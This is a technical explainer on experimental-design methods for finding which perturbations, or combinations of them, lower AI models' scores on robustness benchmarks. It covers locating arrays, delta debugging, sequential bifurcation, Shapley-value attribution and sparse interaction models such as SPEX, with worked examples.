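In the basic theory, a test fails whenever it contains a harmful interaction. But a perturbation usually lowers an AI model's success rate without reducing it to zero, and the measured rate varies by chance. A tester could count any score below a cutoff as a failure. Suppose a model's true success rate is 90% in ten of the 12 tests above and 78% in the two that contain B2 with C3, and the cutoff is 84%. With 100 independent questions per test, there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one score falls on the wrong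 side of the cutoff. With 500 questions, the chance is well below 1%.

A single misleading result can lead a tester to the wrong cause. If test 10 passes by luck, test 7 is the only failure and the results point to A2 with C3. Seidel, Sarkar and colleagues (2018), in *Separating interaction effects using locating and detecting arrays*, address this by requiring greater separation, which is the minimum number of tests in which any two candidates differ. The 12-test array has a separation of 1, because only test 10 distinguishes those two pairs. With a separation of 4, a tester could lose any three results and still tell any two candidates apart.

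| Factors and settings | Separation 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 factors, 2 settings | 14 | 19 | 24 | 30 |
| 15 factors, 2 settings | 17 | 22 | 29 | 34 |
| 100 factors, 2 settings | 31 | 39 | 46 | 53 |
| 10 factors, 3 settings | 34 | 46 | 57 | 66 |

These are the numbers of tests in Seidel's arrays, so the 15 perturbations in *Brittlebench*, each treated as on or off, would need 34 configurations for a separation of 4. Testing the clean prompt, every single perturbation and every pair would take 121.

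Asking a language model more questions in each test also reduces random error, but it doesn't correct flaws in the test itself, such as the possibly infeasible scenes in *LIBERO-Pro2.0*. A faulty scene gives the same misleading result however often the robot attempts it, so the tester needs other configurations that distinguish the same two suspected causes.

Seidel, Colbourn and Syrotiuk tested the effect of separation on invented data with ten factors, five of which mattered. They added random noise in proportion to the range of the results. With an array of 28 tests and separation 1, the analysis missed one of the five factors at 20% noise, found all five at 30%, and missed one again at 40%. With an array of separation 3, it ranked all five above every irrelevant factor at up to 50% noise. But this array had 58 tests, so part of the improvement may come from having about twice as much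 data. Running the 28 tests twice would have been a fairer comparison. The irregular results from the smaller array also suggest that chance played a part.

They used a regression method called orthogonal matching pursuit, which works much like the procedure for the 75 factors. At each step it adds the term that correlates most strongly with the remaining residuals. This lets an array built to locate one interaction find several in turn, as long as one effect stands out at every step. Otherwise, the method can choose the wrong causes. In a system Seidel invented with two equally strong terms, it picks two other terms that happen to fit all the results exactly, so the tester can't see the error from the fit.

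Influential factors are also harder to find when their effects are very unequal, because noise that is small beside the largest effect can hide the smallest. In a simulation with 100 factors and 10% noise, each coefficient was half the size of the one before. An array with separation 1 recovered five of the nine factors that mattered, and one with separation 4 recovered six. A developer could therefore find the perturbation that causes most of the failures but miss a harmful pair with a smaller effect.

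One remedy is to use the array only for screening, as Aldaco and colleagues did, and then measure the few selected perturbations in a full factorial experiment. But the perturbations must still be mild enough to avoid a floor effect.

### Forbidden combinations

Ordinary arrays are designed for systems where every combination of settings is possible. The four language perturbations in Colosseum V2, for example, don't meet this condition. *Constrained locating arrays for combinatorial interaction testing* (2018) and *Constrained Detecting Arrays* (2021) adapt the arrays to systems with forbidden combinations.

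Even then, some causes can't be separated. If a tester's software can add a certain kind of noise only to grayscale images, the noise and the noise-grayscale pair occur in the same valid tests, so no array can show whether the noise would do harm in a color image. The tester would have to change the software or treat the two as one perturbation.

### Coverage without location in AI testing

Researchers have used covering arrays to test AI models. Chandrasekaran and colleagues, for example, used them to choose the answer orders they gave GPT-3.5 Turbo. Arif and colleagues observe that such work on deep learning aims to make tests diverse and coverage broad, rather than to model how interactions affect behavior.

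The most detailed recent example is *M$^3$-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026), which tested four models that answer questions about images. Wan and Wang changed each image in five ways and each question in five ways, each at four strengths, giving 400 joint conditions per image-question pair. They ran all 400, so they could check what a smaller selection would have missed. For the two Qwen models, 26 to 29% of the questions that passed the clean test and all 40 single-change tests still failed in at least one joint condition.

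A covering array of 25 conditions found 53 to 57% of the vulnerable questions. Starting with the strongest changes found 65 to 68% with the same number of tests, and following an order learned from other models' failures found about 80%.

The array did poorly because it guarantees only that every pair of factor values appears together. Wan and Wang treated the type and strength of the image change, and the type and strength of the text change, as four factors. Their array therefore combines blur with scanner-like spelling errors once, at one of the 16 possible combinations of strengths. In one of their examples, four of those 16 combinations changed a correct answer to a wrong one, so an array would have about a one in four chance of including a harmful combination.

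If the tester instead treated each complete image change as one factor and each complete text change as another, every joint failure would involve only two factors, but covering all the pairs would take all 400 conditions. Whether failures are "low-order" therefore depends partly on how the tester defines the factors.

No published study appears to have used a locating or detecting array to find which perturbations make a machine-learning model fail. Existing work on these arrays deals mostly with constructing them and with computer networks. A first trial might need no new model runs, because *TESTNAV* already has results for its full grid. A researcher could take the scores for only the configurations in a locating array, infer from them which perturbations cause failures, and check the answer against the full results.

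## Delta debugging and sequential bifurcation: choosing each test from the last result

A locating array fixes the whole list of tests before the first result comes in. A tester who can run the tests one at a time can instead use each result to choose the next test, and stop testing perturbations that already look harmless. Delta debugging does this for one failed item, and sequential bifurcation does it for the average score of a suite. These methods come from software debugging and computer simulation, where repeating a run often gives the same result, but this happens less often with AI models.

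### A browser crash cut down to three actions

Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002), in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, automated a task that programmers did by hand, removing pieces of an input that crashes a program until only a minimal failing set remains. This set still causes the failure, but removing any one member makes the failure disappear. It may not be the smallest failing set, because finding the smallest could require testing every subset.

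Their algorithm starts with a set that fails and works as follows.

1. Divide the set into n parts, beginning with n = 2.
2. Test each part by itself. If one fails, keep only that part and return to n = 2.
3. If none fails, test each complement, which is the whole set minus one part. If a complement fails, discard the missing part and continue with the others.
4. If no complement fails either, double the number of parts and repeat. Stop when every part has one member and no test fails.

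The same subset can come up several times, so the software stores each result and reuses it.

The main case study was a crash in the Mozilla web browser. A user had reported a long series of steps that ended with printing a page. Zeller and Hildebrandt recorded 95 user actions, and their software cut them to three in 82 test runs: opening the print dialog from the keyboard, pressing the mouse button on "Print", and releasing it. The software then reduced the page itself from 896 lines to one in another 57 runs. The two searches took 35 minutes in total on a 500 MHz computer. A further character-by-character search showed that the tag for a selection list was enough to crash the browser.

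That last search took 26 tests. A variant called isolation took seven on the same line because it looks for just one relevant piece. It narrows the difference between a passing set and a larger failing set until it is as small as possible. If every test clearly passes or fails, isolation needs at most about log₂ k tests for k pieces.

### Eight perturbations on one prompt

Suppose a tester applies eight perturbations to one prompt, and the model answers wrongly only when perturbations 3 and 7 are both present. The simplest search removes the perturbations one at a time and restores each one only if the model answers correctly without it.

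| Test | Removed | Perturbations on | Answer | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | wrong | leave out 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | wrong | leave out 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | right | put back 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 3, 5, 6, 7, 8 | wrong | leave out 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 3, 6, 7, 8 | wrong | leave out 5 |
| 6 | 6 | 3, 7, 8 | wrong | leave out 6 |
| 7 | 7 | 3, 8 | right | put back 7 |
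| 8 | 8 | 3, 7 | wrong | leave out 8 |

The tester finds the pair in eight tests. One pass is enough if adding a perturbation never repairs a failure. Otherwise, the tester has to repeat the pass on the remaining perturbations until a pass removes none, which can take up to 36 tests.

Delta debugging takes 16 new tests on the same prompt. It first tries perturbations 1–4 and then 5–8, and the model answers correctly both times because each half contains only one culprit. It then tries 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8, again without a failure. The seventh test, with only 1–2 removed, reproduces the wrong answer, and the eighth removes 5–6 as well. Searching 3, 4, 7 and 8 in the same way takes eight more tests. Ten of the 16 tests try a subset by itself, and none of those subsets contains both culprits.

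Repeated isolation does slightly better than either. The tester tries perturbations 1–4, 1–6 and 1–7. Only the last test fails, so 7 is a culprit. With 7 kept on, the tester tries adding 1–3, then 1, then 1–2, and finds that 3 is the other culprit. A seventh test confirms that 3 and 7 are enough to cause the failure.

The next table shows how the number of tests grows when two culprits lie in opposite halves of the list. It gives a range for delta debugging because the number depends on the culprits' exact positions.

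| Perturbations | One by one | Delta debugging | Repeated isolation, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 14–18 | 7 |
| 16 | 16 | 20–26 | 9 |
| 32 | 32 | 26–34 | 11 |
| 64 | 64 | 32–42 | 13 |

Splitting saves tests when one test can rule out a large block of perturbations. It saves little when there are few perturbations, because the blocks are small, or when there are many culprits, because nearly every block contains one. If the failure needed all eight perturbations, delta debugging would run 26 tests and remove nothing, whereas trying to remove them one at a time would reach the same conclusion in eight.

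Zeller and Hildebrandt ran into an extreme case when they fed a million random characters to a Unix program called FLEX. Their software reduced the input to 2,122 characters in 494 tests. It then took more than 10,000 further tests to remove one more character, because FLEX crashed only when all the others were present.

Most robustness suites apply far fewer than 32 perturbations to an item at once, so one-by-one elimination is usually the sensible choice for a single prompt. Delta debugging becomes useful when a perturbation is split into many small edits, for example to find which of 200 misspelled words in a long document changed the answer.

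### A greenhouse-gas simulation with 281 factors

Bettonvil and Kleijnen (1997) presented sequential bifurcation as a way to find the few important factors among hundreds in a simulation. Their case study was IMAGE, a Dutch model of the greenhouse effect. Bettonvil (1992), in *Factor Screening by Sequential Bifurcation*, had already described screening IMAGE's carbon-cycle module, which calculates the carbon dioxide concentration in 2100 from 281 factors.

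The method puts the factors in a fixed order. Let R(i) be the result with factors 1 to i on and the others off. If effects simply add up, the total effect of factors i to j is

R(j) − R(i−1)

The analyst must know in which direction each factor pushes the result, and must define "on" so that no effect is negative. No member of a group can then have a larger effect than the whole group. If the group's total effect is below the chosen cutoff, the analyst can discard the whole group. Otherwise, the analyst splits it in two.

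With all 281 factors off, the simulated concentration was 987.51 parts per million, and with all of them on it was 1,495.66. After 80 runs, Bettonvil had found 32 factors with effects above 5 parts per million, and the effect of every remaining factor or group was below that cutoff. He chose the cutoff during the search and calls it more or less arbitrary. A lower cutoff would have required more runs and produced a longer list of factors. Testing one factor at a time would have taken 282 runs.

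As a check, he estimated the effects of eight factors again with a balanced design of 16 runs. The largest effect, from turning temperate forest into farmland, was 30.2 parts per million in the search and 26.1 in the check. The search also found four factors that earlier analyses had neglected. The diffusivity of the oceans, which experts had thought important, stayed below the cutoff in both the search and the check.

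### Group screening for a test suite

The same procedure works on a suite's average score. In this invented example, a language model answers 90% of clean questions correctly. The tester has 16 perturbations. Number 6 lowers accuracy by 12 points and number 11 lowers it by 8. The tester turns on half of the perturbations, discards any group that causes no drop, and splits the other groups.

| Perturbations on | Accuracy, % | Conclusion |
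|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | |
| 1–16 | 70 | All 16 cost 20 points |
| 1–8 | 78 | 1–8 cost 12 and 9–16 cost 8 |
| 1–4 | 90 | Discard 1–4 |
| 1–6 | 78 | Discard 7 and 8 |
| 1–5 | 90 | Discard 5; 6 costs 12 |
| 1–12 | 70 | Discard 13–16 |
| 1–10 | 78 | Discard 9 and 10 |
| 1–11 | 70 | Discard 12; 11 costs 8 |

The search takes nine configurations, compared with 17 for the clean questions and every perturbation alone. Bettonvil's worst-case formula, for c culprits among k factors, is approximately

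1 + c + c × log₂(k/c)

For 1,024 factors, this gives 12 runs with one culprit and 65 with eight. Neighboring culprits take fewer runs to find because they stay in the same group for longer. In an example with 128 factors and three culprits, the worst case is 20 runs, but the search takes only 16 because all three culprits are in the second half. A tester can save runs by listing the most suspicious perturbations next to each other.

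When many perturbations cause failures, the search no longer saves any configurations, but it never runs more than k + 1 of them because it only uses the results R(0) to R(k).

Sequential bifurcation needs fewer configurations, but not necessarily fewer answers for the same precision. With a separate set of 500 questions for each of the nine configurations and accuracy near 80%, each estimated drop has a standard error of about 2.5 points. A balanced factorial design with the same 4,500 answers would estimate all 16 main effects with a standard error of about 1.2 points. Like a fractional factorial design, sequential bifurcation is therefore worthwhile mainly when each new configuration takes a lot of time or money.

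### Opposite effects in one group

Grouping goes wrong when one perturbation lowers the score and another raises it. Kleijnen, Bettonvil and Persson (2003), in *Finding the Important Factors in Large Discrete-Event Simulation*, applied sequential bifurcation to a 92-factor model of an Ericsson supply chain. They could usually predict the direction of an effect. For example, faster transport reduces the stock in process and therefore the cost.

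Perturbations are less predictable. In *Brittlebench*, for example, padding lowered Llama 3.3 70B's score on school mathematics by 4.5 points, while extra material raised it by 11.8. If those effects added up, a group with both changes would show a 7.3-point gain, and the tester would discard the padding along with the rest of the group.

Kleijnen and colleagues recommend individually testing any factor whose direction of effect is uncertain, which adds one configuration per factor. In a simulation with several outputs, a factor may raise one output and lower another. *Factor Screening for Simulation with Multiple Responses* (Shi, Kleijnen and Liu, 2012) therefore sorts the factors into batches whose members all change a given output in the same direction.

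A tester who can't predict the directions could begin with several random groups instead of one. If 16 perturbations are split randomly into four groups of four, any two perturbations have a 20% chance of sharing a group. A second random split lowers the chance that they share a group both times to 4%, but it requires testing four more configurations.

The tester can also detect some cancellation by counting the questions that go from right to wrong instead of measuring the change in accuracy. This needs no extra configurations if every configuration uses the same questions, but the tester must know how many answers change by chance.

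Kleijnen and colleagues end by checking the discarded factors. On one version of the supply chain, they held the important factors fixed and switched all the others from low to high together, which made no significant difference. The check takes only two more configurations and would detect many small effects that add up. It would miss two discarded factors whose effects cancel, because it switches both at once.

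Single items can also cancel each other's effects. Zeller and Hildebrandt describe a program that fails whenever an opening HTML tag has no closing tag. Given one complete pair of tags and one unmatched opening tag, delta debugging may remove the closing tag from the pair and report the opening tag that remains, although the unmatched tag caused the original failure. Removing one perturbation from a prompt could likewise let another cause a failure that the first had prevented.

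One remedy is to count a test as a failure only if it shows the same symptoms as the original failure. For one program, Zeller and Hildebrandt's software reduced an input of 1,000 random characters to two when any crash counted. When the crash had to occur at the same place in the program, 60 characters remained, and the number of tests rose from 55 to 3,547. For a language model, the equivalent is to require the same wrong answer.

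### A pair divided between groups

Now suppose that perturbations 3 and 11 lower accuracy from 90% to 70% when applied together but have no effect separately, and that the other 14 are harmless. If the tester runs 1–8 and 9–16 as separate groups, both score 90%, and neither result reveals the pair. The tester can tell that something was missed only because applying all 16 lowers accuracy by 20 points.

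Sequential bifurcation calculates the second group's effect as the difference between the full stack and 1–8, so the tester finds no drop from 1–8 and assigns a 20-point drop to 9–16. The search discards 3 with the rest of its group and eventually attributes the whole drop to 11. A developer who tested 11 alone would find it harmless.

Kleijnen and colleagues avoid this with mirror runs, which reverse every setting in a configuration, like the eight reversed configurations in the fractional factorial example. Let R′(j) be the score with 1 to j off and the rest on. The average effect of perturbations i to j is then

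½ × {[R(j) − R′(j)] − [R(i−1) − R′(i−1)]}

For 1–8 this is ½ × {[90 − 90] − [90 − 70]} = −10, and the result for 9–16 is also −10, so the tester keeps both groups and eventually finds both perturbations. The mirror runs raise the total from nine configurations to 16. Testing every perturbation alone would have taken 17 and missed the pair. To show that 3 and 11 interact, the tester still has to run 3 alone, 11 alone and the two together.

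In the Ericsson study, it took 21 scenarios, each with five runs, to reduce the 92 factors to 11 without mirror runs. An analysis with mirror runs found the same 11 factors but different effect sizes, so Kleijnen and colleagues conclude that interactions were important. Even with mirror runs, the method assumes heredity, so it can miss two factors that interact but have unimportant main effects.

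Floor effects cause a related problem because the search begins with every perturbation on. If perturbations 1–8 already reduce a robot's success to zero, 9–16 will look harmless. Milder severities would help. Another option is an older version of sequential bifurcation that measures each group with everything else off, but it takes almost twice as many runs (29 instead of 16 in the example with 128 factors) and would also miss the divided pair.

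### Random outputs and wrong branches

When each test is chosen from earlier results, one wrong result can also misdirect the rest of the search. If the model given the prompt with eight perturbations answers wrongly 90% of the time when 3 and 7 are both on and 10% of the time otherwise, each test has a 10% chance of giving a misleading result. The chance that all eight steps of one-by-one elimination are correct is then 0.9⁸, or 43%.

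If the model happens to answer correctly while both culprits are on, the tester keeps the harmless perturbation they just tried removing, and the final set is too large. If the model happens to answer wrongly without perturbation 3, the tester discards a culprit. The remaining perturbations can then reproduce the failure only by chance, so the tester tends to keep them all.

Running each test five times and taking the majority result raises the chance of eight correct steps to about 93%, but takes 40 runs instead of eight. The tester should then run the final set several more times, both whole and with each member removed. In delta debugging, stored results should also come from repeated runs, because the search will reuse a result that was wrong by chance. Even with ordinary programs, Zeller and Hildebrandt could not reliably reproduce two of their 42 crashes.

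In the suite-level example, suppose the tester keeps any group that appears to lower the score by at least 4 points. With 500 separate questions per configuration, an 8-point drop will appear smaller than 4 points about 6% of the time. The search must keep perturbation 11 in four such decisions, so it has roughly a one-in-five chance of losing it. Using 2,000 questions per configuration reduces that risk to below 1%, but raises the total from 4,500 answers to 18,000.

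The tester can vary the sample size during the search. Kleijnen and colleagues write that they could have used fewer than five runs in the early stages, when a group's total effect is large compared with the noise. Shi and colleagues use a sequential probability ratio test, which adds runs until the evidence is strong enough to classify a group as important or unimportant.

Changes over time are harder to detect than random noise. Experimenters usually randomize the order of their tests so that a gradual change doesn't look like the effect of a factor, but an adaptive search can't do this because each result determines the next test. If a provider updates its model halfway through and performance drops, the drop will seem to come from whichever group the tester is examining. Repeating the clean configuration at every stage would reveal the change, but it adds one configuration to test per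 stage.

### Several minimal failing sets

Any of the several selection lists on the Mozilla page might have crashed the browser, but delta debugging reported only one. Zeller and Hildebrandt consider this efficient, since a programmer can fix the first fault before looking for others. A developer who would have to retrain a model after each discovery has more reason to find all the causes first.

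Suppose the prompt fails when perturbation 5 is on, and also when 3 and 7 are both on. Removing perturbations in numerical order leads to 5 alone, because the model still gives the wrong answer after 3 is removed. A tester who removed 5 first would instead find 3 and 7, so each order identifies one real cause and misses the other.

To find any other minimal failing sets, the tester turns off perturbation 5 and runs the other seven together. The model still fails, and seven more tests identify the set of 3 and 7. The model then answers correctly in two final tests, one without 5 and 3 and one without 5 and 7, so no other minimal set exists if adding perturbations never repairs a failure. The whole search takes 18 tests, while testing every subset would take 256.

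Zeller and Hildebrandt used the same approach on a compiler crash that disappeared when they turned on all 31 of the compiler's optimization options. In seven tests, they found one option that prevented the crash by itself. They removed it from the list and found another in seven more tests. With the remaining 29 options on, the compiler still crashed, so they stopped.

This takes few tests only when there are few minimal sets. Eight perturbations can have as many as 70 minimal sets, which happens if any four together cause the failure but no three do. In that case a tester learns more from the number of perturbations the model can tolerate than from a list of the sets.

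## Dividing a joint drop among its causes: Shapley values and sparse interaction models

When perturbations 3 and 11 lower accuracy by 20 points together but do no harm separately, more testing can confirm that both are necessary, but not how many of the 20 points belong to each. Testers who have to list every perturbation's contribution usually use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing what a group produces among its members. Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, dates the rule to 1953. Its inventor, Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". In a robustness test, the players are perturbations, a coalition is the set that is switched on, and its worth is the drop in success.

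### The average over all orders

Suppose a tester switches on k perturbations one after another and notes how far the score falls at each step. The size of each fall depends on which perturbations are already on, so the tester repeats the exercise for every possible order. A perturbation's Shapley value, or share, is its average fall over all k! orders. With y(S) again standing for the success rate when the set S is on, the formula is

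φ(i) = Σ over every S without i of [ |S|! × (k − |S| − 1)! / k! ] × [ y(S) − y(S with i) ]

where |S| is the number of perturbations in S. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which the members of S, and no others, come before i. These orders are only a way of averaging, and the software can apply the active perturbations to the input in the same sequence every time.

This formula is the only rule that satisfies all four of the following axioms. The shares must add up to the full drop (efficiency). Two perturbations that add the same harm to every set must get equal shares (symmetry). A perturbation that never changes the score must get a share of zero (the null-player condition). If a tester adds up the scores from several tasks, each perturbation's share of the combined drop must equal the sum of its shares for the individual tasks (additivity).

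In the invented example where typos, paraphrase and layout have main effects of −10, −10 and −12.5 points, the Shapley shares are about 9.2, 9.2 and 11.7. Apart from rounding, these shares add up to the 30-point drop, while the main effects add up to a drop of 32.5 points. A main effect gives equal weight, one quarter, to each of the four settings of the other two perturbations. The Shapley value gives a weight of one third each to the settings with both others off and both on, and one sixth to each setting with only one on.

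### Three answers about new paint

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* includes all four configurations for the clearance change S09 and the appearance change S13. The scenes that combine them may be faulty, but the numbers still illustrate the calculation. The robot policy π0.5 loses 23.3 points with S09 alone, 0.8 with S13 alone and 80.8 with both.

| Order | Harm added by S09, points | Harm added by S13, points |
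|---|---|---|
| S09 first | 23.3 | 57.5 |
| S13 first | 80.0 | 0.8 |
| Average (Shapley share) | 51.7 | 29.2 |

S13 therefore has a single-perturbation drop of 0.8 points, a leave-one-out gain of 57.5 and a Shapley share of 29.2. A developer who only repaints the objects can expect the 0.8-point drop. Restoring the original paint while keeping the new clearance would recover 57.5 points for π0.5.

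The share of 29.2 is the average gain from fixing the paint problem when the developer is equally likely to fix it before or after the clearance problem. No pair of configurations differs by that amount. The share is useful when the contributions have to add up to 80.8, but it poorly predicts what happens if only the paint changes. Subtracting it from the clean rate of 93.3% gives a prediction of 64.2%, but π0.5 actually scores 92.5%.

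### Why each change gets half of the interaction

The two separate drops total 24.2 points, so 56.7 of the 80.8 points appear only when both changes are present. The Shapley value gives each change half of this extra loss, or 28.3 points, on top of its own drop. The four success rates give no reason to prefer an equal split to any other. Restoring either the paint or the clearance would remove all 56.7 points, so each change is necessary for the extra loss.

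The equal split follows from the Shapley axioms. Another rule could divide the drop in proportion to the separate drops, which would assign 78.0 points to S09 and 2.8 to S13. That rule violates additivity, and it is undefined for perturbations 3 and 11, since neither does any harm alone. But it uses the same measurements, and its shares also sum to the full drop. In some settings, only one order makes sense. If a factory always changes the containers before repainting them, S09 accounts for 23.3 points and S13 for 57.5.

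One can defend equal division as even-handed, but it is a convention that no test can prove right. If a software error in the combined scenes had caused the loss, the calculation would still divide it the same way and attribute 29.2 points to the paint.

### Performance drops between hospitals

When a medical model does worse at a new hospital, its developer has the same problem as the user of a stacked suite, because several things have changed at once and only two results are available. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) estimates the results for the missing combinations, then uses Shapley values to divide the change in performance among the things that changed.

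Zhang and colleagues' players are the processes that generate the data, such as the distribution of patients' ages, or the distribution of vital signs among patients of a given age. Each combination takes some of these from the new hospital and the rest from the old one. No records exist for such a mixture, so they reweight the old hospital's records, giving more weight to those that resemble the new hospital's in the relevant respects. They calculate the weights with classifiers trained to distinguish the two hospitals' records.

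The method depends on strong assumptions. The analyst must know the causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which, and have data on every variable in it. Each process must be able to change independently of the others. Every kind of case at the new hospital must also occur in the old records, since reweighting only changes how much each existing record counts.

Zhang and colleagues use a model that predicts Y from X to show why the causal graph matters. In one version, Y causes X and the distribution of Y shifts. In the other, X causes Y and the distribution of X shifts. The model's error rises by the same amount in both, but the cause is the shift in Y in the first and the shift in X in the second. Performance figures alone are not enough to tell the two cases apart.

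Their formulas for a simple linear case also assign blame to a shift that does no harm on its own. Suppose the model has learned the correct slope of 1, and the input has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Moving the input's mean to 2 doesn't change the squared error. Changing only the true slope to 2 raises the error by 1, and making both changes raises it by 5. The Shapley shares of that increase are 2 for the input shift and 3 for the slope change.

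Zhang and colleagues report that, unlike the alternatives they tried, their method found the correct attributions on artificial and partly artificial datasets with known shifts. In a more realistic test, they trained a model on intensive-care records from the American Midwest to predict which patients would die, then tested it on 250 records from the South. They had removed some older patients from the Midwestern data to create a known shift in age. The Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, rose by 0.0366, and the method attributed 0.0108 of this (29.5%) to age.

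They then added older patients to the training data and retrained the model. Its performance in the South improved by 10.8%, and the gap between the regions shrank by 36.6%. Retraining on the merged data, or on the few Southern records alone, worked less well. The result confirms that age was worth fixing, but it doesn't verify the 29.5% figure, because the regions also differed in ways nobody had planned, and retraining changed the model as well as the data.

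A second study used tissue images from five hospitals and divided each drop in accuracy between two causes, a change in the images and a change in how images relate to the diagnosis. It attributed most of the loss to the change in the images, in line with earlier evidence that methods for adapting to new images help on this dataset. Zhang and colleagues mention a parallel method from 2023, by Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, that separates only these two causes. They also acknowledge that their weights vary noticeably between estimates and describe the work on health data as a proof of concept.

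A perturbation suite avoids most of these difficulties because the tester decides which perturbations are on and can run the mixed cases directly, without a causal graph or reweighting. The remaining difficulty is the number of cases to run.

### The cost of exact shares

Exact Shapley values for k perturbations require the score of every subset, which takes 2^k configurations, or 16,384 for 14 perturbations. Even one missing configuration can considerably change a perturbation's share of the drop. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* tested π0.5 on the combination of S09, a new table texture (S22) and a gripper timing fault (D13), but ran only one of the three possible pairs. Texture alone raised success slightly, to 94.2%, and the timing fault alone lowered it to 83.8%. If texture makes no difference when added to either S09 or D13, texture's share of the drop is about −0.6 points. If texture and S09 together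 cause the same collapse as paint and S09, texture's share is about 9 points.

Zhang and colleagues calculate exact shares only when there are few candidates and otherwise use published approximations. In one common approximation, the tester switches on the perturbations in a random order, records the drop each one adds, and repeats this with new random orders. After m orders, the standard error of a perturbation's share is the standard deviation of its recorded drops divided by √m. In the robot example, the paint adds either 0.8 or 57.5 points to the drop, so the standard deviation is 28.3 points, and 100 random orders would give a standard error of 2.8 points.

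If adding a perturbation never raises the score, each addition lowers it by between zero and the full drop D, so the standard error of a share estimated from m random orders is at most D/(2√m). For a 30-point drop, 100 orders therefore bring the standard error to 1.5 points or less. With 14 perturbations, this means scoring up to 1,302 configurations, 13 intermediate ones per order plus the clean case and the full stack, which all orders share. Sampling error in the scores adds further uncertainty. The estimated shares add up to the measured drop after any number of orders, so a correct total doesn't show that the individual shares are accurate.

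Running each order backward as well can greatly reduce the number of configurations needed. If no interaction involves more than two perturbations, a single order and its reverse give the exact shares, apart from noise in the scores. This works because each pair's extra loss is assigned to one member in the first order and to the other in the reverse, so averaging the two splits it equally. The two orders take 2k configurations for k perturbations, or 28 for 14, and these are the same ones that sequential bifurcation uses with mirror runs.

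Under this assumption, a perturbation's share also equals the average of its single drop and its leave-one-out gain. In the example with typos, paraphrase and layout, these averages are 7.5, 7.5 and 10 points. They total 25 instead of 30, so there is a three-way interaction.

### Success as a sum of signed effects

Shapley shares compress the results into one number per perturbation. A tester who wants to keep the interactions can instead write the success rate as a sum. Let x_i be +1 when perturbation i is on and −1 when it is off. Then

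y = F(∅) + Σ F(i) x_i + Σ F(i,j) x_i x_j + terms for three or more perturbations

and each coefficient is

F(T) = average over all 2^k configurations of [ y × the product of x_i for every i in T ]

This is the Walsh-Hadamard expansion, which some papers call a Fourier transform. It has 2^k coefficients and reproduces every configuration exactly. For π0.5 and the two changes, it is

y = 67.1 − 25.8x₁ − 14.6x₂ − 14.2x₁x₂

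with x₁ for S09 and x₂ for S13. The coefficient of a single perturbation is half its main effect. The Shapley share is

φ(i) = −2 × Σ over sets T of odd size that contain i of F(T)/|T|

This formula has no pair terms because the main effects already include half of each pair's extra loss. Two models can therefore have the same shares but very different pairwise interactions.

The expansion saves tests only if most of its coefficients are close to zero, which is the sparsity assumption again. The invented test with seven perturbations has 128 coefficients, but only five are nonzero: the average, three main effects and one interaction. If a tester knew in advance which five mattered, five well-chosen configurations would be enough to measure them. Sparse recovery methods find the important coefficients and estimate them from the same limited data.

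With a modest number of perturbations, a tester can list a coefficient for every combination up to a chosen size, run randomly chosen configurations, and fit the coefficients with the LASSO, a form of regression that penalizes the sum of their absolute values so that many become exactly zero. Fourteen perturbations give 470 coefficients for combinations of up to three, including the average. With hundreds of perturbations, the list becomes too long.

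### SPEX and the search for interactions among 1,000 words

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for explaining a language model's output on long inputs. The method replaces parts of the input (words, sentences or patches of an image) with a placeholder and records how the output changes. In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score words separately credit "never" and "fails" with positive sentiment, although the positive meaning comes from the two words together.

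SPEX is designed to use aliasing. Its configurations make each estimate a sum of many coefficients, and most of these sums are expected to contain only one large coefficient, which SPEX must then identify. In the eight-configuration test of seven perturbations, for example, reversing either B or C changes the sign of the ambiguous −6 estimate, but reversing any of the other five does not, which identifies the pair B and C as its source.

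Reversing the inputs one at a time would take too many tests for a long text, so SPEX reverses groups of them. It chooses the groups using an error-correcting code, which lets a receiver reconstruct a message even when some of its digits arrive wrong. SPEX can therefore still identify the right interaction when a few signs are misleading. Whenever it finds a coefficient, it subtracts that coefficient from the other sums, which often reveals another.

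The number of model calls is roughly 3 × 2^b × 5 × log(n) for n inputs, where a larger b allows for a larger number of important interactions. The table gives the counts for b = 4 and b = 8.

| Inputs | Calls, b = 4 | Calls, b = 8 | All combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,008 | 16,128 | 256 |
| 14 | 1,344 | 21,504 | 16,384 |
| 22 | 1,344 | 21,504 | 4,194,304 |
| 100 | 1,968 | 31,488 | about 10³⁰ |
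| 1,000 | 2,688 | 43,008 | about 10³⁰¹ |

For a suite with eight perturbations, even the smaller design needs more tests than a full factorial. SPEX starts to save tests at about a dozen perturbations with b = 4, but only at 15 with b = 8.

Kang and colleagues measured accuracy by predicting the model's output for 10,000 new random configurations of each input. They report R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the average, and negative for anything worse. These results use b = 8.

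| Task and input length | SPEX | Best method without interactions | Interactions up to pairs | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 | −0.25 |
| Film reviews, 512–1,013 words | 0.73 | 0.61 | not feasible | −4.78 |
| Questions on several articles, 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.63 | −1.09 |
| Questions on several articles, 32–63 sentences | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.13 |
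| Questions on one passage, 256–511 words | 0.48 | 0.44 | not feasible | −5.29 |

On most of these inputs, SPEX is clearly better than methods that ignore interactions, but an R² near 0.5 leaves about half of the variation unexplained. On the longer sets of articles, a plain model with all pairwise interactions does slightly better. SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, mostly predicts worse than a constant. Kang and colleagues point out that Shapley values are meant to add up to the full output, not to predict the output for partial inputs. This is also why paint's share of 29.2 points was such a misleading estimate of the effect of paint alone.

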